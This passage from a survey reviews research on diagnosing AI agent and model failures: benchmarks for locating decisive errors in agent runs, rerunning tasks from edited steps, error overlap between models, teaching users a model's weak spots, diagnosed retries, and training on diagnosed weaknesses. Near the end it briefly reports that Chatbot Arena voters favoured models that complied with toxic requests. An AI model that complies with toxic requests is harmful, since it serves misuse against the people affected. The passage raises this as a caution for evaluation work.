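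Real runs often don't have exactly one decisive error. The agent could also have saved this run at step 6 by checking A's current price before ordering, so a correction at either of two steps would have worked. Researchers usually choose the earliest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, instructs its judge model to choose the earlier step if a later one only repeats or amplifies the same mistake. A run can also have no decisive error, though a judge required to name exactly one step will still name one. For example, if the agent had also sent the flour to the wrong address, the task would still have failed after correcting either mistake alone.

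### The datasets of 2025

MAST, one of three collections from 2025 that shaped this field, is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in systems where several agents work together. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the modes were derived from 150 runs, while *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives a figure of more than 1,600, presumably for the larger set labeled afterward. In MAST, failures to verify results were also frequent in runs that succeeded, which makes it harder to read the labels as causes of failure.

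TRAIL records errors turn by turn and sorts them into reasoning, planning and execution errors. Even strong long-context models had trouble finding them.

The third dataset, Who&When, directly tests whether models can identify the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced it with annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Models had to name the agent and the step responsible, and they were bad at finding the step. Later papers report the best accuracy for finding the step as either 14.2% or below 10%.

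Part of the problem lay in the reference labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases in *DoVer* and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had started over with a new plan at least once, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step; some cases had more than one problem. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the cases whose labels were certain and in 7% of the others.

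High accuracy can be just as misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failed runs on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A rule that always picks the last step as the error matched 88% of the labels in one set and 96% in the other. A judge model that scored 90% on such runs might have learned only that the labeled error is usually the last step.

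### Mistakes that only a screenshot reveals

In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work with images. Of the 270 failed runs they collected, 107 were on computer screens (median 167 steps) and 163 were in simulated physical environments (median 11 steps). In one run, an agent misread a grade of B on a worksheet as an A at step 26. It then applied a full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83.

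Two people annotated each run independently, then discussed their answers and agreed on a "source error", the earliest error that contributed to the failure. A source error need not be decisive, because the run might have failed without it. They also recorded the stage where the error arose (one of six, such as observation or reasoning) and its mechanism (one of nine, such as misinterpretation or use of stale information).

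Each of five models then diagnosed all 270 runs in three setups, for a total of 4,050 attributions. In the first setup, the model received the whole run in a single request. In the other two, it could use tools to look up records and images, through Codex Harness in one and DeepSeek Harness in the other. The table gives the range of scores across the five models.

| Setup | Locating the source error | Classifying it |
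|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.9–36.5 | 14.2–30.6 |
| With Codex Harness | 33.1–41.1 | 24.4–35.6 |
| With DeepSeek Harness | 31.0–39.8 | 25.6–35.0 |

These scores, out of 100, include partial credit, so they overstate how often the models were right. A model that names step 11 when the reference is step 10 still gets 25 points for locating the error. Even the model with the best score, 41.1, therefore matched the reference exactly in at most 41% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Harness scored highest for classification, but it named the right mechanism in only 33.3% of runs, and both the right stage and mechanism in 22.6%.

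The tools helped partly because models without them more often returned no answer, which scores zero. This explains most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement with Codex Harness. Kimi K2.6 improved greatly even on runs it answered both with and without the tools.

The models' explanations were much more convincing than their diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to explain how the error spread through the run. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Harness, the links it drew between events scored 84.9 out of 100 for being supported by the record. But the events it listed matched the reference with an F1 of only 15.0 out of 100, and the links with an F1 of 2.9. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged whether the record supported each link, so the 84.9 may be too high.

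To test how much the images matter, the researchers removed them all and had GPT-5.6 Sol diagnose the runs again. In 145 of the runs, at least one fact needed for the diagnosis appears only in an image. On these, the classification score fell from 37.6 to 30.9, and the number of runs where the model identified the right mechanism fell from 53 to 42. On the other 125 runs, the classification score hardly changed. The location score fell by 2.1 points in the first group and 3.7 in the second, but differences that small may well be due to chance, since the model diagnosed each run only once per condition.

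Classification drops because a text log can leave out the evidence of an error. In the worksheet run, the log contains the agent's statement that the grade is A, and every later step is consistent with it. Only the screenshot shows that the agent misread the grade, so an evaluator who keeps only the text has no evidence for the label.

### Errors linked in a graph

In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a causal error graph of a run instead of reducing it to one step. The graph separates three things that evaluators often lump together. A failure is a bad outcome, such as a wrong answer or an unfinished task. An error is a mistake that helped cause a failure. An anomaly is something odd that did no damage, such as a needlessly repeated search. Every error must have a path to a failure, through links that mean "causes", "amplifies" or "contributes to". Anomalies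 appear in the graph without causal links.

In the flour run, the misread stock figure would be an anomaly. The outdated price list would be an error that causes a second error, the choice of supplier A. That second error contributes to the failure, which is exceeding the budget.

Their benchmark, CEG-Bench, contains 100 such graphs for failed runs by the model GLM-4.6 on web research, customer service and coding. An average graph has 3.9 errors, 2.5 anomalies and 7.5 causal links. The researchers also used each graph to estimate how much correcting each error alone would help. Only 13 of the 391 errors had a high estimated benefit. By this measure, most of the runs had no single error that clearly decided the outcome, but the researchers didn't rerun them to check.

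The researchers' own diagnostic program, CEG-Agent, did best with Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 51.6 out of 100 when similar descriptions counted as matches, and 20.5 when errors and links had to match exactly. About 10 of the 51.6 points come from parts of the score that are nearly automatic, such as dividing the run into steps. It scored 2.0 on exact causal links between errors. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same model, scored 49.6 with similar matches and 19.3 with exact ones when it received the run already divided into steps.

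The reference graphs are uncertain. Language models made them, and eight human experts later drew their own graphs for the same 100 runs. The two sets agreed fairly well on what had gone wrong, scoring 71.5 on the lenient measure and 47.1 on the strict one, but poorly on which errors had led to others, scoring only 20.1 on exact causal links.

Yang and colleagues started with 150 failed runs and kept the 100 on which two model-based annotators, Claude Code and Codex, had no remaining objections to the graph. This filter removed 21 of the 50 web research runs, compared with 14 and 15 runs from the other two groups. It makes the benchmark's labels cleaner but removes the ambiguous failures, where an evaluator most needs to know how far to trust a diagnosis. The human experts saw only the 100 remaining runs, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed with the models on the 50 discarded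 ones. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the graphs and then helped to approve them, so errors it tends to miss had a good chance of remaining.

The annotators, who did not know the correct answers or test results, marked no errors in 15 of the 100 graphs, although every run had failed. That leaves 85 of the original 150 failures with a causal diagnosis. A program can also gain points on the 15 empty graphs by finding no errors. Claude Code found none in 11 of them and averaged 87.1 across all 15 under lenient scoring. On the 85 runs with marked errors, it scored 43.0, compared with 48.6 for CEG-Agent.

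### Replacing a step and running the task again

All these labels come from reading a finished run, so they are no better than quoted passages in the earlier ranking of evidence. To test whether a step was decisive, an evaluator can restore the task to that point, change the step and let the agent continue. Ma and colleagues did this with DoVer, and Zhao and colleagues resumed their runs just before the source error. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) and *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaced individual steps.

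| Study | What changed | Success after the change | Success of the same rerun without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, web and general tasks | A plan or instruction | 17.6–27.5% | – |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | A plan or instruction | 49.0% | – |
| Bonagiri and colleagues, programming | One step, with up to three proposals for each | 41.2% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | The agent learned what its source error was | 30.9% | – |
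| Canale and Soulis, best of 13 models | One action | 55.8% | 4.5% |

The last column matters because a second attempt may succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, without any diagnosis. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Their tasks differ from those in the other studies, so this figure can't simply be subtracted from the other rows, but it shows that a success rate of 20% or 30% may have little to do with the diagnosis.

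A failed rerun is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as refuted only if the agent carried out the change and still made little progress. One refuted diagnosis was that an agent hadn't found a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and when told to open it, it failed again. Between 29% and 67% of the diagnoses on web and general tasks remained inconclusive, often because the agent couldn't follow the new instruction. In *Fine-MFA*, one agent's source error was looking for a can in the wrong place. It corrected that error but then put the can in a drawer instead of on the counter, so the diagnosis may have been right even though the task failed again.

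Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four benchmarks. But they reran the task only for the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of those repairs. For the other 354, they predicted the outcome instead of executing the remaining steps. On the programming tasks, a method that has the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures without identifying which step went wrong, so a high repair rate doesn't prove that a method diagnosed the error correctly.

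Canale and Soulis have the most convincing design. Their agents handle refunds, emails and stock for a simulated online shop, and a program checks the result. A diagnosing model sees the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its original action at the same step:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

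The difference was 51.3 percentage points for the best model, Grok 4.7, and 32.3 for the lowest of the 13. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers started with 124 failures and kept only the 62 that recurred reliably, so the results don't apply to occasional mistakes. Five of the 62 were failures that no model could repair.

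One run shows how a failure can have more than one decisive step. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five when it repeated its original action. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five attempts instead of none. Five attempts are too few to be sure about step 34, but a benchmark with a single correct step would have marked that step wrong without testing it. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent succeeded in none of its attempts instead of three.

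Agreement between models about which step failed is a poor substitute for a rerun. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs. Blaming the last step didn't work well either. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to do so, its causal repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

### Restoring the run faithfully

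A rerun is a fair test only if the restored task matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked whether it does, using tools that fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and continued every copy with the same fixed actions. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

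The final result of the task never changed in this experiment, so it's unclear how often such mismatches would invalidate a real diagnosis. But comparing restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that evaluators also compare an unedited restored run with the original and publish how often the two agree. They found no such figure in the earlier rerun studies they examined, including DoVer and CausalFlow. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem with a simulated shop that has no randomness of its own, and their software checks that every earlier step produces identical output before it changes anything.

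Evaluators must also restore the agent's environment to match the transcript. If they edit the transcript of the flour run after step 6 so that the agent appears to have ordered from B, supplier A will still send 28 sacks and an invoice for €700. To test step 4, they have to return the environment to its state before the order, which is easy with a simulated supplier but may be impossible with a real one.

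## Does knowing the failure modes help people choose, predict or repair models?

Finding out why a model failed takes far more work than counting its failures, so the diagnosis ought to have some practical use. It might help a buyer choose a better model, a user learn when not to trust one, or a developer repair one. To test these claims, researchers need to check whether a repair guided by a diagnosis fixes more errors than a second attempt without one, and whether a choice guided by failure modes turns out better than one guided by accuracy scores. Many studies make a weaker comparison or none.

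### Pairs of models that fail on different items

Someone who can use two models wants a pair whose errors fall on different items, because each can then cover for the other. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, looked for such pairs among 17 models, from GPT-5 down to small open ones, using published item-level results. The measure is called Jaccard similarity:

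overlap = items that both models fail ÷ items that at least one of them fails

If one model fails 20 items, another fails 30, and 10 of these are the same, then both models fail 10 of the 40 items that at least one of them fails, an overlap of 25%. The failures of four leading models overlapped by 68% to 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions about, for example, length and punctuation. Another group of four overlapped by 55% to 63% on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, and four models of the OLMo family overlapped by 57% to 62% on GPQA. Madhyastha considers values around 60% moderate and takes them as a sign that the models partly complement each other.

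But models that fail often will share many failures by chance. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is:

e₁e₂ ÷ (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)

The OLMo models answered only 23% to 38% of multiple-choice questions correctly overall. At those rates, unrelated errors would overlap by 48% to 57%, so the models' actual overlap of about 60% is only a little higher than chance would produce. Grok 4 and GPT-5 solved about 80% of the maths problems, so unrelated errors would overlap by only 11%. Their actual overlap was 61%, so they tend to fail on the same problems.

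Scoring faults may have added to the overlap. GPT-5's multiple-choice accuracy is 59.7%, but its F1 averaged over the answer options is 86.5%. These two measures are normally close, so the program that extracts answers may have missed many of GPT-5's.

Madhyastha also reports that task-specific scoring changes the rankings. The new scores measure how many instructions a response obeys, or check whether a number equals the reference answer. The old score measured how many words a response shares with the reference text, and it ranked the small model OLMoE (3.5%) above Kimi K2 (0.7%). Kimi K2 leads by 85.1% to 69.7% when the two are scored on obeying instructions. This is a good reason not to grade instruction following by shared words, but it doesn't show that a breakdown of errors improves on accuracy, since the new scores are themselves a kind of accuracy.

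Madhyastha did not test whether pairs with low overlap perform better when combined, and other studies give reasons for doubt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, which makes them less likely to complement each other. It also reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both failed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

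To benefit from complementary models, a buyer needs to know which one to trust on a new question. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the list of complementary models itself depends on how many tokens each model may use.

None of this requires knowing the failure modes. The overlap calculation uses only ordinary item-level data on which items each model got wrong. Failure modes might help when two models have similar accuracy, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues find distinct error patterns across model versions and families. Their suggestion about when to pay for the larger Gemini model is sensible, but a customer could also decide by comparing the two models' accuracy on calculation questions.

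### Teaching people where a model fails

Users must decide whether to trust a model before they know if its answer is right. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to help by describing to people the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. This did not make people more accurate when they answered MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

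One possible reason was that there were no patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues checked this by measuring the coverage and error ratio of groups of questions. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model got at least a third of the questions wrong.

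Such groups exist, but a better model has fewer of them. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, five groups qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one group qualified for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of the errors, so a user who memorised that pattern would have no warning about almost nine in ten of them.

These groups are school topics and subjects, not causes of error, so someone with a table of subscores could write the same warnings. In the maths part of MMLU, every subject qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the warning is simply against using this model for maths, which readers could also have concluded from the overall maths score.

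Another possible reason was that automated methods describe the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues gave four methods the questions a model had failed and had a judge model rate how well the descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method, which shows a language model all the failures and asks what they have in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and dataset. The clustering method from the 2023 study scored 2.4 to 3.1 when it was given only the questions. The researchers considered a description that scores 4 usually good enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often omits something important. Adding the model's written reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others, sometimes because the descriptions shifted towards general statements about how many steps a problem takes.

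Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier study had measured success. A person may know that a model is bad at abstract algebra and still get the question wrong, because they are bad at it too. They therefore measured whether people could predict the model's failures. Twenty participants saw 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the AI. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 study and decided again for the same 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large relative to the differences between people (a Cohen's d of 0.88).

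The gain is uncertain because no group repeated the questions without being taught. People may do better the second time simply because they have thought about the questions for longer. The results by subject also suggest that participants didn't always apply the patterns as intended. They improved from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught failure patterns. They got worse on machine learning (from 50% to 8%) and moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%), apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit.

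A more demanding experiment would give one group the failure patterns, another the model's accuracy in each subject, and a third only its overall accuracy. Without that experiment, we can say that people probably predict failures better after a lesson about the model, but we can't say that they need to learn its failure modes.

### Does a diagnosed retry beat a plain one?

If a developer knows that a model misread a question, a second attempt can address the misreading. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested this on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023. The system applies a set of rules to the equations in a failed response to assign it one of eight error types. It then retries the question, preceded by worked examples chosen for that type.

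On new questions, the system uses a trained classifier to predict the type. The table shows how common each type was among 1,068 failures on the training questions and how often the classifier recognised it.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Recognised by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, correct arithmetic | 23.8% | 69.2% |
| Misread the question | 23.7% | 38.2% |
| Computation error in a good plan | 12.7% | 42.5% |
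| Never computed a necessary intermediate value | 10.7% | 62.8% |
| Set up symbols but never solved for them | 8.8% | 87.1% |
| No rule applied with confidence | 8.2% | 51.7% |
| Never engaged with the question | 6.8% | 95.3% |
| Response cut short | 5.2% | 98.9% |

The classifier is best at recognizing the failures that are easiest to see. It misses more than half of the misreadings and computation errors, so many retries would address the wrong fault. When its confidence is low, the system retries without a diagnosis, which happened in 28% of cases. The recognition rates measure agreement with the rules' own labels, so they don't show how often the classifier or the rules find the real cause.

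Hegde retried the 1,068 training failures with and without a diagnosis from the rules. Retries with a diagnosis repaired 18.5% of the failures and retries without one repaired 15.1%, a statistically significant difference of about 36 questions. A plain second attempt therefore accounts for most of the repairs.

On the test questions, where the classifier supplied the diagnoses, Hegde could compare only 94 pairs of retries. A real five-point advantage would have reached significance only 14% of the time, so the test can't show whether imperfect diagnoses help.

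Retries also do damage, because the system sometimes flags a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. Suppose it flags N answers, of which a share π are really wrong. Let R be the share of the wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of the correct ones that it spoils. The number of correct answers then changes by:

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

Retrying flagged answers raises accuracy only if π, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is greater than D ÷ (R + D), where R is the share of wrong answers that retrying repairs and D is the share of correct answers that it spoils. In the test, the system flagged 540 answers, 473 of them wrong. It repaired 58 of the wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones (D = 74.6%), for a net gain of 8 questions out of 1,319. At these rates, at least 86% of the flagged answers must be wrong for retrying to help, and 87.6%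 were.

Better diagnoses would help only a little. If they raised the repair rate by the same 3.4 points as on the training questions, the system would repair about 16 more of the 473 wrong answers. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector of wrong answers, with the same number of retries, would lead to only about 66 more correct answers.

Repair is difficult because most of the failures contain no isolated mistake to fix. In 67.1% of them, every equation is true. In one question, for example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result, all without an arithmetic error, to get $82 instead of $18. At most about 16% of failures had any correct steps before the first false equation, so a retry usually has to start from scratch.

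Hegde detected more of these semantic failures by turning the response into a small program, changing one number in the question, and checking whether the program's result matched the model's answer to the changed question. This check rejected 81.4% of the wrong plans and misreadings it could test, but it also rejected 45.5% of correct responses. Using it to choose between the first and second answers raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, which was not statistically significant. These rates may not carry over to a stronger model, which might make more isolated slips and repair more of them.

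### Advice written from past failures

A developer can also use a diagnosis to improve the instructions for future questions. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a language model assigns each failure to one of six categories, such as misreading, calculation error or knowledge gap. The method then groups the failures by question type and topic, for example calculation questions about thermodynamics. For each group, it writes advice based on the mistakes and adds it to the prompt.

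With GPT-3.5-turbo, the most effective version of the advice improved a procedure called Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.1% on GPQA and from 48.8% to 64.6% on MMLU. The model already scored 64.0% on MMLU when simply asked the question, so the advice there mostly restored accuracy that Self-Refine had lost.

Hou and colleagues compared their method with other self-improving agents and with the same prompts without the advice. Neither comparison shows whether the advice has to match the model's failures. A general reminder to read the question carefully and check each step might have worked equally well. The most effective version also used a separate set of questions to choose the best style of advice for each category, an advantage the plain prompts didn't have.

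General self-criticism can improve accuracy substantially even when a model isn't told its failure modes. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), Self-Refine raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash on programming problems from 60.0% to 72.5%, while sampling several answers and selecting one reached 66.0%. Gemma 4 gained nothing from Self-Refine and stayed at 74.5%. A study of whether diagnosis helps therefore needs a general self-criticism control for each model it tests.

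### Training on diagnosed weaknesses

Developers can also train a model on the kinds of questions it fails. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of capabilities, from broad at the top to narrow further down, and looks for branches where the model does badly. GPT-4o mini, for instance, correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. Another language model then writes training questions for the weak branches.

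On the MATH benchmark, this training improved Llama 3.1 8B 2.5 times as much as training on an equal number of questions written for a generic description of the capability the benchmark tests. Some of that advantage may come from variety, since a list of specific weaknesses probably produces more varied questions than one general description. The researchers could have separated the effect of variety from the effect of targeting weaknesses by also training on questions written for randomly chosen branches of the same tree.

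*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared EvalTree with randomly chosen data and also tested a new method, CRAFT. The new method starts from grading rubrics, which list the separate requirements of a good answer, such as citing the right statute. It groups similar requirements and finds the groups that the model fails most often. Each method supplied about 1,000 training examples in law or finance, and the same language model answered them all. The researchers then tested the trained models on 13 other benchmarks.

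| Model and subject | Random data | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

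EvalTree beat random data in five of the eight cases and scored an average of 0.7 points higher across all eight. CRAFT beat random data in all eight, by an average of 3.1 points, although most of that gain comes from two models. The researchers tested each trained model more than once but apparently trained it only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance in training. The random data lacked CRAFT's grouping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing weak groups over strong ones.

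The size of the groups seems to matter a great deal, and targeting real weaknesses can give worse results than choosing data at random. When Gupta and colleagues took all the weak groups from a single level of the tree instead of choosing the best level for each weakness, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.1 or 43.6 in law, compared with 46.9 with random data.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for industrial procurement, reports a cleaner comparison. The researchers added training questions either on topics where the model was failing or on uniformly chosen topics, keeping the total number of tokens the same. On 5,000 held-out questions, the targeted version won only 51.6% of comparisons.

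A different strategy, copying a model's typical errors into its training data, has failed in at least one case. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers studied the errors that small models made in multiplication and sudoku, inserted similar ones into a fifth of the training examples, and trained the models to notice and correct them. The models did not learn to correct themselves.

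### When a useful grouping is enough

A developer choosing training data doesn't need to know exactly why a model fails. If a model does badly on tax questions, more tax questions may help whether it lacks the rules or misapplies them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects weak skills with a simplified version of DINA, the model of skills and slips from educational testing, and states that its gains don't require an exact diagnosis. The developer can also adjust the approach after seeing the results. In *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), an agent groups the errors made by a model that reads text in images. The agent then generates similar examples, trains the model on them, tests it on difficult held-out images and checks that nothing else has got worse. If the results disappoint, the agent changes the recipe or revises its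 analysis of the errors.

Choosing between models also requires only a grouping, provided that the differences recur on new items. A grouping used to warn users must be one they can recognise before they see the answer. "Often fails on questions with 'all but'" is a usable warning even if nobody knows why the phrase causes trouble. "Often drops an intermediate result" may be a better diagnosis, but users can't tell from it which questions to avoid.

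Knowing the cause of an error matters when different causes need different fixes. A calculator helps with arithmetic slips but not with misread numbers, and Hegde's diagnosed retries depend on choosing examples for the right fault. Developers also need to know the cause to decide whether the model should change. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, Zeng and colleagues found a group of questions on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. The grouping was accurate, but a developer who treated the low ranking as a weakness in communication and trained on the winning answers would have taught GPT-4 to comply with toxic requests.

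Developers also need the cause, or something close to it, to know how far a correction should extend. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) points out that a failure mode identifies the wrong behaviour but not where the correction should stop applying. Its method therefore generates new cases around each failure, including some where the correction shouldn't apply. Suppose a developer teaches a model to subtract the number after "all but". The model will now answer the original bakery question correctly, but subtracting would be wrong if the question asked how many loaves were left, because the answer would be 12.
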